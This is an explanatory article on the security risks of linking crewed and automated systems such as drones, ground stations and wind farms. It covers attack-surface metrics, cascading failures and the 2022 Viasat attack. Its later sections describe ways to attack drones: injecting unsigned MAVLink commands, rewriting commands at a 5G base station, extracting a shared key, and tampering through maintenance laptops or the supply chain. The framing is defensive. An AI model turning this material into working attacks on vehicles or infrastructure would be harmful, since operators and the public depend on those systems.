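# Security risks of linking human-operated and automated systems

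## What is a mixed system, and what is its attack surface?

A mixed system is a set of human-operated and automated components that exchange data or commands to do a job together. The military version is called manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles carry out one mission. Civilian examples include a control room that runs wind turbines at unstaffed sites and an emergency dispatch centre that sends a drone ahead of the ambulance. Engineers use the term operational technology for computers that run physical equipment such as turbines, valves or substations, to distinguish them from office computers that handle documents and email.

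The components must exchange data to work together, and a component that accepts data from a partner may also accept it from an adversary. An interface is any point where a component takes in or gives out data, commands, power or physical access. The attack surface is all the interfaces through which an adversary could enter the system, extract data from it or influence it.

### One aircraft, one ground station, four drones

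In an invented example, a pilot flies a crewed aircraft alongside four drones to search an area. An operator directs the drones from a ground control station, the equipment people use to command and monitor an uncrewed vehicle. The station, the aircraft and the four drones each exchange data by radio with all the others. The aircraft and drones use satellite navigation to find their positions. Between flights, a technician plugs the same maintenance laptop into each of them to load software and read the logs. The station is also connected by network to the organisation's planning and logistics software.

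In *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, Sheh, Geappen and Harriss distinguish the uncrewed vehicle from the uncrewed aircraft system, which also includes the operator's control unit and the software for planning, maintenance and logistics. Security analysis should cover the whole system because, as they point out, an attacker may be interested in the drone only because it is the least-protected device with access to the network.

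### Who controls what

A person directs a human-operated component moment by moment, while an automated component acts without a person directing each step. An automated component is autonomous if it also chooses among courses of action. Sheh and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They call a robot automated if it follows a fixed route and stops at an obstacle, and autonomous if it makes decisions from its own sensing and computation.

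Other writers use "autonomy" differently. In *Securing Autonomous Systems* (2006), Hayat, Reeve and colleagues distinguished decision autonomy, a machine's authority, granted by a superior, to make its own choices, from self-capability autonomy, its ability to finish its mission with little outside help. A machine can have one without the other. For example, a drone may have permission to choose its own route but still need satellite signals and a partner's map to do so.

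These labels fit functions better than whole vehicles. The crewed aircraft in the example may carry a collision-avoidance system that takes over the controls when a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground. A drone under manual control typically uses satellite positioning and cameras to correct for wind. Sheh and colleagues explain that an operator who orders slow forward flight into a strong headwind may therefore not realise that the drone is already close to its mechanical limits. So even the "human-operated" drone contains an automated function that depends on a signal from outside.

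In *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume for defence policymakers, Williams and Scharre split autonomy into three independent questions: how the person and the machine share command, how sophisticated the machine's decision-making is, and which task it performs. A toaster and a landmine are alike on the first two, since both work by a simple switch and neither needs a person once set, but they perform different tasks. For the same reason, single scales of autonomy don't transfer well from one use to another. The best-known scale, from the engineering society SAE, runs from level 0 to level 5 and applies to vehicles on public roads. Calling a drone "level 5" means little until someone specifies the task and the environment.

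On the first question there are three usual arrangements. Suppose the software on one drone picks out a vehicle that may deserve a closer look:

- With a human in the loop, the drone waits until the operator approves the detour.
- With a human on the loop, it begins the detour by itself, and the operator can veto it.
- With a human out of the loop, it makes the detour and nobody can intervene in real time.

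One drone can work under all three arrangements at once. For instance, the operator may be out of the loop for wind correction, on the loop for the route and in the loop for leaving the search area. The operator can veto an action only while the radio link works, so an adversary who jams the link (blocks the real signals) puts the operator out of the loop, unless the designers programmed the drone to stop when it loses contact. In spoofing, by contrast, the adversary sends false signals or data that the receiver accepts as real.

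### Measuring an attack surface

The term "attack surface" comes from software security, where companies wanted to know whether a new release was safer than the last one. The two existing measures were poor. Counting the bugs found leaves out undiscovered bugs, which an attacker may use, and gives trivial and serious bugs equal weight. Counting published security bulletins ignores how a particular machine is configured. In 2003, *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, proposed counting attack opportunities instead. These are features that attackers tend to use, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts, whether or not anyone knows of a bug behind them.

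A system's attack surface can be described along three dimensions. The first is targets and enablers, which are the programs and data that an attacker wants to control or needs in order to reach a target. The second is channels and protocols, which are the means of reaching those programs and data. The third is access rights, which determine who may do what. Adding targets or channels, or broadening access rights, makes the attack surface larger.

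Howard and colleagues then compared versions of Windows on 20 such features. Windows Server 2003 in its default state scored far better than its predecessors. Turning on its web server enlarged the attack surface only slightly, but doing the same on the older Windows NT 4.0 enlarged it greatly. The method is designed to compare two similar systems that face the same threats, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

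Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing later gave the idea a formal version, which Tamimi and Lee (2018), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems*, took as their starting point. It covers three kinds of resource: the methods *M*, meaning the pieces of code that serve as entry and exit points for data; the channels *C*, such as network connections; and the stored data items *I*, such as files, through which attacker and system can pass data to each other. Each resource gets a ratio of the damage *d* an attacker could do with it to the effort *e* of gaining the right to use it. The measure is the three sums:

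$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} \frac{d(m)}{e(m)},\ \ \sum_{c \in C} \frac{d(c)}{e(c)},\ \ \sum_{i \in I} \frac{d(i)}{e(i)} \right\rangle$$

A method's damage score depends on the privilege with which its code runs, and its effort score depends on the access rights a caller needs. Suppose an analyst gives full administrator privilege a damage score of 5 and anonymous access an effort score of 1. A routine that runs with full privilege and accepts calls from anyone then adds 5 to the first sum. If the owner restricts the routine to logged-in administrators, with an effort score of 5, it adds 1. The attack surface shrinks because fewer people can reach the routine, even though nobody has fixed a bug or changed what it does.

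### From software to machines with sensors, radios and operators

The definition of *attack surface* has widened to include interfaces that a drone has and a file server lacks. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the term covers every point on the edge of a system, one of its parts or its surroundings where an attacker could try to get in, have an effect or take data out. One version of that wording comes from a US Government Accountability Office report on weapon systems. "Have an effect" is the important addition for machines, because someone who dazzles a drone's camera changes what the drone does without breaking in or stealing anything.

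Tamimi and Lee adapted the formal measure to machinery, with a power distribution grid as their case. They score every connection to an untrusted component, and the program at the trusted end of it, as impact multiplied by exposure. Impact is physical; in the grid it is the electrical load that customers would lose. For a connection, exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = \frac{1}{1+t}$$

where *t* adds up points for protection: up to three each for encryption, for the exchange of keys and for the hash function that helps reveal tampering, plus one point if the line is a wire. An unprotected radio link has *t* = 0 and an exposure of 1. The same link with the strongest option in each category has *t* = 9 and an exposure of 0.1. A bare wire comes out at 0.5, five times as exposed as the well-protected radio.

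Taking over a program also has more impact than tampering with a connection, because the attacker can alter everything the program has permission to change, rather than only the data that crosses the connection. In the example, this makes the software in the ground control station a much more valuable target than the radio link to any one drone.

The points depend on judgement and omit some threats. A jammer needs no key, so an exposure of 0.1 does not guarantee that an order will get through. Tamimi and Lee list operator interfaces among the functions that contribute to the attack surface, but their formula scores only connections and programs, with no term for a person whom an attacker deceives.

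Whether that person belongs in the count at all depends on where one draws the boundary. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, humans and the physical world among them, and its boundary as the frontier it shares with that environment. If the boundary runs around a drone's computer, then the operator, the technician and the navigation satellites are all environment. If it runs around the whole mission, the satellites stay outside, but the operator and the technician become components that an adversary can reach. With the wider boundary, the example has roughly these interfaces (published catalogues are much longer):

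| Interface | What crosses it | What an adversary might try there |
|---|---|---|
| Radio links between station and drones | Orders, video, status reports | Block, listen, send false orders |
| Radio links among aircraft and drones | Positions, sensor data, tasks | Block, listen, pose as a partner |
| Radio link between station and aircraft | Voice, mission data | Block, listen, impersonate |
| Satellite navigation receivers | Position and time signals | Jam or spoof |
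| Cameras and other sensors | Light, heat, radio echoes | Blind or deceive |
| Maintenance port and laptop | Software, settings, logs | Alter software, copy data |
| Station's network connection | Flight plans, stores records, updates | Enter from the office network, or leave towards it |
| Airframes and charging points | Physical access, power | Tamper, steal, cut power |
| Operator's screen and controls | The picture of the mission; commands | Show a false picture, hide an alarm |
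| The operator | Messages, instructions, phone calls | Deceive, overload, bribe or threaten |

The last two rows are separate because either can fail without the other. A convincing phone call can deceive an operator whose screen is accurate, and even an alert, honest operator can act on false information on the screen.

### Faults and attacks

Engineers had precise terms for how systems break long before anyone worried about hostile signals to drones. Avižienis and colleagues arrange these terms in a chain of fault, error and failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and an error is an incorrect part of the system's internal state. A failure occurs when the service users receive departs from what it should be. If a decaying memory chip in a drone (the fault) changes a stored altitude (the error), and the drone transmits that altitude to the crewed aircraft, the drone has failed. Many errors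 never cause a failure, because the software overwrites the bad value before using it. Fault tolerance is design that keeps a system working correctly while some of its parts fail.

The drone's failure is an external fault for the aircraft that receives the wrong altitude, and can continue the chain by causing a new error there. How much time people have to interrupt the chain depends on the connection. Tight coupling means a connection with so little slack that a problem in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in.

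The security terms vulnerability, attack and intrusion all name kinds of fault, so they don't correspond one-to-one with fault, error and failure. Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm, and an attack as a malicious external fault. *Intrusion-Tolerant Middleware* (Veríssimo, Neves and colleagues, 2004) defines an intrusion as the result of an attack successfully exploiting a vulnerability. An intrusion causes errors just as a faulty chip would, and if nothing catches them, a security failure probably follows.

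Howard and colleagues describe a vulnerability as the set of behaviours a system can perform that its designers did not intend. In their example, a program should reject any input longer than 512 characters, but the programmer forgot to check the length, so an overlong input can carry instructions that the machine executes. If a drone used this program to read mission files from the maintenance laptop, the missing check would be the vulnerability, and it might cause no harm for years. A doctored mission file would be the attack. An intrusion would occur once the drone ran the instructions hidden in the file, even if it kept flying normally for the moment.

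An intruder can be an insider. Veríssimo and colleagues prefer to distinguish theft of privilege, where someone gains rights they should not have, from abuse of privilege, where someone misuses rights they do have. A technician who is entitled to load software and knowingly loads a bad version is abusing privilege. In either case, the intruder may then move from the first compromised component to others connected to it, here perhaps from the laptop to a drone and from there to the station. This is called lateral movement. Isolation is meant to prevent it by stopping a compromised component from reading, altering or commanding others, except through permitted channels.

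Two other terms from the study of accidents become even more important when an adversary is involved. A component with a Byzantine fault may behave arbitrarily, including by sending conflicting information to different partners, as when a drone reports one position to the station and another to the aircraft. A common-mode failure occurs when one shared cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail.

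The shared vocabulary can hide a large difference between accidents and attacks, which is that accidental faults happen by chance while attackers choose what to break and when. Suppose each drone has a 1 per cent chance of losing its radio on a given flight, and the four breakdowns are independent. The chance of losing all four is 0.01 to the fourth power, or one in 100 million. That calculation fails if an adversary has tampered with the laptop that the technician plugs into every drone. Veríssimo and colleagues call probabilistic assumptions about malicious faults "risky" because an attacker may cause common-mode faults on purpose. Accidents can have shared causes too, and a botched update from the same laptop could ground all four drones. But an attacker can target the laptop deliberately and wait for a day when the spare radio is away for repair. The one-in-100-million figure therefore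 applies only to independent accidents, and the first question about an adversary is how hard it would be to get access to the laptop.

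## Why does linking systems add ways in faster than it adds parts?

Each new component can link to every component already in the system, so possible links multiply faster than components do. If all *n* components link to one another, each has *n* − 1 partners, and halving the total avoids counting every link twice:

$$\text{links} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The search team of one ground control station, one crewed aircraft and four drones has six components and 15 radio links, one between each pair. Adding two drones would increase the number of components by a third, to eight, but nearly double the number of links, to 28. The organisation could instead route all traffic through the station. This hub design needs one link for each component except the station, so six components need 5 links and eight need 7.

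Suppose an adversary has a 2 per cent chance of compromising any given link during a mission, and success on one link has no bearing on the others. The chance of at least one breach across *L* links is then $1 - 0.98^L$:

| Design | Six components | Eight components |
|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 15 links, 26% | 28 links, 43% |
| Hub | 5 links, 10% | 7 links, 13% |

This calculation, which makes the hub look much safer, treats all breaches as equal. In the hub design, an adversary who captures the station can send orders to every drone, and one who destroys it cuts the drones off from each other and the aircraft. If the station were destroyed in the full mesh, the other five components would still have 10 links among themselves.

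The assumption of independence matters even more. All six radios probably run the same software. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the adversary knows of a flaw in it that opens every link. The chance of a breach in the full mesh then drops from 26 per cent to 2 per cent, but any breach compromises all 15 links. The average number of compromised links is 0.3 in both cases. An owner who can tolerate losing one link but not all 15 should still prefer independent links, despite the 26 per cent chance of a breach, because the chance of losing all 15 is then about 3 in $10^{26}$.

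### Exposure through a neighbour

A component with no outside connection of its own is still exposed if a neighbour has one. Security analysts trace this with an attack graph, in which each point is something an adversary might control and each arrow is a possible step to the next point. Here are two routes to a drone that never connects to the internet. The percentages are invented, and give the chance that an adversary who has got that far completes the next step:

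$$\text{internet} \xrightarrow{20\%} \text{office server} \xrightarrow{10\%} \text{ground station} \xrightarrow{50\%} \text{drone}$$

$$\text{internet} \xrightarrow{10\%} \text{maintenance laptop} \xrightarrow{50\%} \text{drone}$$

Multiplying along each route gives 1 per cent through the office server and 5 per cent through the laptop, or just under 6 per cent combined if the two are independent. Each of two changes would remove only one link, but disconnecting the station from the office network would reduce the total to 5 per cent, while keeping the laptop off the internet would reduce it to 1 per cent. A list of the drone's own interfaces would include its radio and maintenance port but neither of the internet connections.

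Power grids have the same problem. Tamimi and Lee warn that software flaws could let an attacker move from a poorly protected device on top of a utility pole into the control centre, and power companies keep adding such devices.

In 2003 a worm called Slammer, a malicious program that copies itself between computers, reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in the United States. It corrupted the plant's computer control system for five hours, according to the sociologist Charles Perrow (2008) in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*. He gives two accounts of how it got in. In one, the company's business network had several internet connections that bypassed the control room's firewall. In the other, a consultant plugged in an infected laptop. The plant wasn't running at the time. Perrow thought a nuclear disaster would have been possible if it had been, though he didn't explain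 how. Slammer also disrupted Bank of America cash machines and took most South Korean internet users offline, so the plant was probably not a chosen target.

Perrow saw a wider pattern in which companies want their industrial control systems connected to office programs because the data are useful for accounting and other business purposes. Once connected, even a control system that is reliable by itself shares the weaknesses of the office software.

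### Unforeseen interactions and tight coupling

Perrow had studied accidents in complicated technology since the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to his theory of "normal accidents", serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly work out. Tight coupling leaves no time to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device brings further interactions.

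In one of his examples, the telephone company AT&T tried to switch a New York site from the public grid to its own diesel generators as a precaution during a heat wave in September 1991. A protective relay had the wrong setting, and the rectifiers that convert current for the telephone equipment failed. The site fell back on batteries, which last six hours. Nobody noticed until the batteries were nearly flat, partly because some alarms did not work and partly because the three employees who monitored power levels were away at a class about a new alarm system. With the rectifiers out, staff could not switch back to the grid. New York's air traffic control centre lost its links to the pilots it was directing, and airlines cancelled more than 400 flights. No aircraft crashed, because pilots could find another control centre by radio and land elsewhere.

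Parts can interact in unforeseen ways even when none is faulty. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent, and engineers considered these signals normal. The software treated the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. Leveson argues that engineers can study components separately and combine the results only if the components behave the same way together as they do separately, without feedback loops or other indirect effects. Her objection also applies to multiplying the chances of breaching separate links.

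Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, replied to Perrow that some organisations run hazardous technology for long periods with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. They studied examples such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and credited the low accident rates to habits such as paying close attention to small failures and letting front-line workers depart from the rules in a crisis.

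In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticized both Perrow's theory and the high-reliability research. Perrow's theory implies high accident rates for aircraft and nuclear weapons, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining and oil refining, which he placed lower on his chart, have poor records. The high-reliability researchers had mostly studied systems that were not tightly coupled. Airspace designers, for example, deliberately divided airspace into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. On this account, much of the safety comes from how engineers design the links, not only from the type of technology or its operators' good habits.

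High-reliability habits, such as learning from small failures, are also harder to apply to deliberate attacks. People can learn from such failures only if they notice and report them, and Perrow cites an estimate from Carnegie Mellon University's computer emergency team that up to 80 per cent of security incidents went unreported. Some victims did not know that anyone had broken in.

By 2008 Perrow thought the biggest cyber threat to infrastructure came from faulty code combined with integrated rather than modular software. In modular software, separate modules communicate only through defined interfaces, so an intruder who exploits a bug in one application has difficulty reaching the kernel, the core of the operating system. In integrated software, the application is tied into the kernel, so the same bug can give the intruder control of the whole computer. Perrow accused Microsoft of choosing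 integration to keep competitors' programs off Windows.

The mechanism is plausible, but Perrow's evidence was indirect. He relied on studies by Alan MacCormack and colleagues, who found that changing one part of a program affected fewer other parts in open-source software than in comparable commercial products. They measured how design changes spread, rather than intrusions, and could not examine Microsoft's kernels. A hacking contest that Perrow cites gives mixed support. In March 2008 contestants broke into an Apple computer in two minutes, while one running Microsoft's Vista lasted a day, even though Perrow considered Apple's design the more modular of the two. Contestants failed to break into a computer running Linux, the most modular of the three. Perrow conceded that he could not prove that faulty software, much of it Microsoft's, caused the break-ins he described.

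### Networks that depend on each other

Physicists have tried to calculate how far failures spread when two systems need each other. The best-known model comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. It has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the station. A component works only while its partner works and while it remains connected to the main cluster of its own network. A cascade then goes as follows:

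1. Some of the stations fail, and so do the computers that depend on them.
2. The losses break the power network into pieces. Stations outside the largest piece stop working, and their computers stop too.
3. These losses break up the computer network. Computers outside its largest piece stop working, and take their stations with them.
4. The process repeats until neither network loses anything more.

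If each network has randomly placed links, with an average of *a* per component, a single network keeps a main cluster as long as more than 1/*a* of its components survive the initial damage. The interdependent pair needs about 2.46/*a*. With four links per component, a single network can therefore lose up to 75 per cent of its components before it breaks up, but the pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent. The collapse is also abrupt, because about 31 per cent of the components are still working when the cascade ends if the initial damage is just short of the threshold, but almost none are if the damage is slightly greater.

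Highly connected components also lose their usual benefit when networks are linked. A single network with a few highly connected components and many poorly connected ones withstands random failures well. When two networks depend on each other, a highly connected component in one may rely on a poorly connected component in the other, which a little damage can cut off.

The 2010 *Nature* paper by Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues uses the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 as its real-world example. Power stations shut down, causing communications failures that made the power failure worse.

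*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) argues that real grids work differently from the model. When a power line fails, electricity reroutes and may overload another line hundreds of miles away, so failures do not only pass from neighbour to neighbour. The model also leaves out the communication network's purpose, which is to let a control centre see an overload and reduce supply or demand before more lines fail.

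To find out how much this mattered, they simulated the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes (points where lines meet), and disabled 5 per cent of the nodes at random. They then varied the share of grid nodes with a communication link, under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Effect of more links |
|---|---|
| Communications have reliable backup power | Grid becomes more robust |
| Communications may fail where customers lose power | Grid becomes more robust |
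| Power equipment fails as soon as its communication link fails | Grid becomes less robust |
| Buldyrev and colleagues' rules | Grid becomes less robust |

Korkali and colleagues consider the third assumption unrealistic because the industry designs its equipment to avoid that dependence. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht modelled linked power grids in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011). In their model, a moderate number of connections made a large cascade in one network up to 70 per cent less likely, because the other network could absorb some of the load. The risk rose again when there were too many connections.

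Buldyrev and his co-author Shlomo Havlin have since accepted much of the criticism. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review they wrote with Valdez, Shekhtman and others, presents such models as demonstrations of possible mechanisms rather than predictions about particular systems, and notes a lack of real data. In it they agree that a control network whose failure never disables grid equipment can only make the grid more robust, but add that control-system failures have often played a crucial part in real blackouts.

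The disagreement is therefore about whether a component stops working when its link fails. Even the reassuring simulations involve random failures and a control centre that tries to help. An attacker who took over that centre could use the same links to cut off customers.

### The Viasat attack

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems went offline on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which provided internet access across Europe. Thousands of wind turbines that shared the network lost their connection. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) traces the break-in to a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect to an internal network from elsewhere. From there the attacker moved through the trusted management network and sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once, overwriting data they needed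 to get online. Because the modems accepted commands from the management network, the attacker did not need to break into them one by one.

Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, said at a 2023 conference that the attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the network's 110,000 to 120,000 modems, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. The attackers also flooded Viasat's servers with requests, which kept modems from reconnecting.

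In 2022 Viasat had found no evidence that the attackers used its normal process for updating modem software, but The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, an account of Colaluca's talk, reports that they delivered the destructive program from a server that distributed updates. Colaluca also said the company still did not know how the attackers had first got into the VPN.

The German Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022) blamed Russia and described the apparent aim as disrupting Ukrainian communications. But the German turbine manufacturer Enercon also used Viasat's network to monitor and control its machines. In a statement reproduced by Evwind, Enercon reported that the outage affected 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended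 on its service.

The turbines kept generating electricity in automatic mode, but Enercon could no longer monitor or reset them remotely, so a service team had to travel to any turbine that needed a reset after a fault. Grid operators could still limit the turbines' output. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022) reported that Germany's cybersecurity office expected no effect on grid stability because these operators had redundant communications. By 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack, Enercon had reconnected more than 95 per cent of the turbines, according to a company update in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*.

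An inventory of interfaces would have listed many separate satellite modems at Enercon's wind farms, but all of them depended on one management network, much as the search team's six radios depend on the same software. Unlike the components in Buldyrev and colleagues' model, the turbines did not fail when they lost their links, because they could run for a while without instructions. But the longer the outage lasted, the more turbines would have developed faults and waited for a technician to visit.

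### When another link reduces risk

Many of the wind farms had no backup connection, so Enercon began preparing equipment that would use the mobile phone network and recommended a backup for all new projects. A backup connection gives an attacker another way in, but it also makes a wind farm harder to cut off.

Suppose again that an adversary has a 2 per cent chance of compromising each link, and that a compromised link can be used either to break in or to block communication. Adding the backup raises the chance of a break-in from 2 to about 4 per cent, because an intruder needs only one of the two links. It also lowers the chance that the wind farm is cut off from 2 to 0.04 per cent, provided the links are independent, because the adversary must defeat both. Whether the backup is worth adding depends on what an intruder could do with it. A link that only reports faults may be well worth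 adding, while one that can also stop the turbines needs more justification.

Operators also rely on links to make repairs. Viasat fixed some of the damaged modems with over-the-air updates and had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors by the end of March. Without remote management, the attacker could not have disabled so many modems with one set of commands, but Viasat would have had to repair or replace every faulty modem by hand, including those that failed for ordinary reasons.

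A count of interfaces doesn't measure this trade-off. Tamimi and Lee's score is better because it includes physical impact, but it doesn't subtract for the outages that a connection helps prevent, so Enercon's backup links can only worsen the score.

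## Where can an attacker get in?

Most research on attacks against uncrewed vehicles covers one type of vehicle or link. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a paper by Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh for a 2026 security conference, combines this work into a single classification. It covers air, ground, surface and underwater vehicles, and sorts attacks by the link the attacker uses and by whether the attack comes before, during or after deployment.

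The map draws on a search of Scopus, an index of academic publications, for engineering and computing papers from 2015 to 2025. The search found 2,935 distinct records. Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts and kept 1,899 studies. They agreed on 99 per cent of the records that neither had marked as uncertain, but at this stage they read the full text of only the 16 uncertain ones. The map leaves out classified intelligence and private military tests. It is a guide to what researchers publish and cannot show how often attackers use each route.

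### During the mission

The link between a vehicle and its control station carries orders to the vehicle and sends back video and status reports. An attacker within range can jam a radio link, and can also send orders to the vehicle if the messages lack authentication (proof of who sent them). Radio jamming does not affect a fibre-optic tether, but someone with access to the cable can tap it and copy the data.

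Vehicles also send each other their positions and tasks. In a Sybil attack, one attacker pretends to be many vehicles and can outvote the real ones when the group decides something together, such as which vehicle should lead. A compromised vehicle can also report a false position under its own identity, which may send its neighbours onto a collision course.

An attacker can get in through links to infrastructure, such as mobile phone networks, Wi-Fi and cloud computers. In *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested drone control over 5G. The phone network encrypts data between the drone and the base station, but the base station decrypts it before passing it on. In a software simulation, an attacker who controlled the base station changed the decrypted commands and took over the drone's navigation, while the network still showed a working connection.

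They also tested commercial Nokia equipment, with computers standing in for the drone and its control station. The default configuration allowed another subscriber's device to contact both. When that device sent them unwanted traffic, 12 of 210 commands failed to arrive. When it bounced the traffic off another machine, 34 of 209 were lost. The attacker did not need to break any encryption or alter a command.

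Vehicles use satellites for navigation and long-distance communication. False navigation signals can lead a vehicle off course. The weak point in satellite communication may be the vehicle's modem, which an attacker can reach through an exposed management connection or an unpatched flaw. The Viasat attackers disabled modems through the company's management network without having to interfere with the satellite signal.

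### MAVLink and message signing

Many drones exchange commands and status reports in a format called MAVLink. The two main open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, use it to communicate with ground stations. According to *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), operators use MAVLink to upload missions and to set a drone's home position and its geofence, the boundary it must stay within. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues report in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) that MAVLink has over 300 commands, including some that change the flight path or open a parachute.

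Each MAVLink message contains a checksum, a number calculated from the contents that reveals accidental corruption. It doesn't stop an attacker, who can change the contents and calculate a new checksum. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) explains that the first version of MAVLink had no authentication or encryption, so anyone who could transmit on the right frequency could inject commands. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes early tests on real hardware in which a researcher named Marty showed that injected messages could compromise a drone in flight.

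MAVLink 2 added optional message signing. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh's table of protocols lists MAVLink as having no authentication, which overlooks this option but fairly describes many drones in use. PX4 leaves signing disabled until someone installs a key. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* calls the open default "intentional for development and testing" and makes the companies that build drones responsible for securing them. ArduPilot's *Security* likewise makes users responsible for securing the radio link, and treats the ground station as trusted unless signing is enabled. Sonaglio and colleagues add that some operators leave signing disabled because it makes drones and ground stations easier to connect.

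On 31 March 2026 the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), an entry on the missing authentication in PX4. It rates the severity 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", because anyone with access to an unsigned MAVLink connection can send any message, including one that opens a command line on the drone. The score doesn't measure how many attackers have tried this. The underlying record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), credits Dolev Aviv of the company Cyviation with reporting the problem and lists no known exploitation at that time.

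Signing works as follows, according to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*. The drone and the ground station share a secret key of 32 bytes. The sender adds 13 bytes to each message, containing a link number, a timestamp and a signature:

$$\text{signature} = \text{first 48 bits of SHA-256}(\text{key} + \text{message} + \text{link number} + \text{timestamp})$$

The plus signs mean the sender joins the items end to end. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a number that nobody can feasibly predict without knowing the whole input. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the signatures differ. A guessed signature has a one in $2^{48}$ chance of being right, or about one in 281 trillion. The timestamp prevents an attacker from resending a recording of a genuine order to return home, because the receiver discards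 any message older than the last one from the same sender on the same link.

Signing would let a drone reject the commands that Sonaglio and colleagues rewrote at the base station, but it could not restore the ones that never arrived. Eavesdroppers can also still read signed messages. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* lists a few types of message that the autopilot accepts unsigned, such as the "heartbeat" that announces a device's presence.

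The shared key is a more serious limitation for a mixed system. PX4 uses a single key for all devices that communicate with one another, so any device that holds it can sign messages as any other. If the search team's ground station, crewed aircraft and four drones all used one key, an attacker who extracted it from a captured drone could impersonate the station to the other three drones.

Even a command from the real ground station may be harmful, because a signature proves only that the sender had the key, not that the command is safe. Amorim and colleagues consider an attacker, such as a disgruntled employee, who controls the ground station and sends valid, authenticated commands. According to ArduPilot's documentation, a drone should not open its parachute while climbing, but earlier researchers found that the software did not enforce this.

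### Before the mission

Before a drone flies, technicians install its firmware (the software that runs the hardware), calibrate its sensors and test it. They connect by cable, memory card or short-range wireless. Operators often use the same connections to load the mission plan, which contains the route, geofence and instructions for cameras or other equipment.

Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh argue that people tend to trust these connections, which makes them a good place to tamper with a mission. An attacker who controls the maintenance laptop can alter the route or the firmware without attacking a radio link, and the change may have no visible effect until the drone is in the air. The danger is greatest when drones operate for long periods without a stable connection to the ground, because operators have less chance to notice and correct the problem.

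The rules for signing MAVLink messages sometimes treat a USB connection as trusted. The MAVLink specification suggests that a drone could accept all unsigned messages that arrive over a "secure channel", such as a local USB cable. ArduPilot does not support signing on its USB port, which technicians use for firmware and MAVLink, but owners can turn MAVLink off there. An earlier version of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* described a setting that required signatures on every link except USB. PX4 now requires them on all links once a key is in place.

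The exemption gives an owner who loses the key a way to regain control. It also adds little risk from a stranger who can plug in a cable, since that person can probably also remove the memory card that holds the key. But it leaves an opening for malware on an honest technician's laptop, which gets physical access whenever the technician connects the laptop. PX4's stricter rule stops that malware only if the laptop has no copy of the key.

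PX4's change also made installing the first key riskier. The earlier design accepted a new key only over USB, while the current one accepts the first key over any link. An attacker who reaches a drone before its owner has set a key can install one and lock the owner out. PX4 therefore advises owners to install the key over a trusted connection before using the drone on an untrusted one.

A more direct defence is to sign the mission plan and firmware. If the planner signs the mission file and the drone checks the signature before accepting it, an infected laptop between them can delay the file but cannot alter it unnoticed. The planner's computer still has to be secure. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh recommend such checks but found that public guidance rarely sets out a full procedure.

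Attackers can also get in earlier, through the supply chain. A supplier may deliver a component with altered firmware, or a technician may buy a counterfeit USB adapter that installs a backdoor, a hidden way into the drone. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh refer to documented cases of compromised laptops and counterfeit adapters. The press reports they cite cover a virus in the US drone fleet, supply-chain attacks on the drone industry and malicious USB devices that criminals used to install ransomware at American companies. These reports are good evidence that attackers use such routes, but weaker evidence that they often reach a flight controller. The two also acknowledge that much of the technical research on this phase was done on other industrial and embedded computers.

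### After the mission

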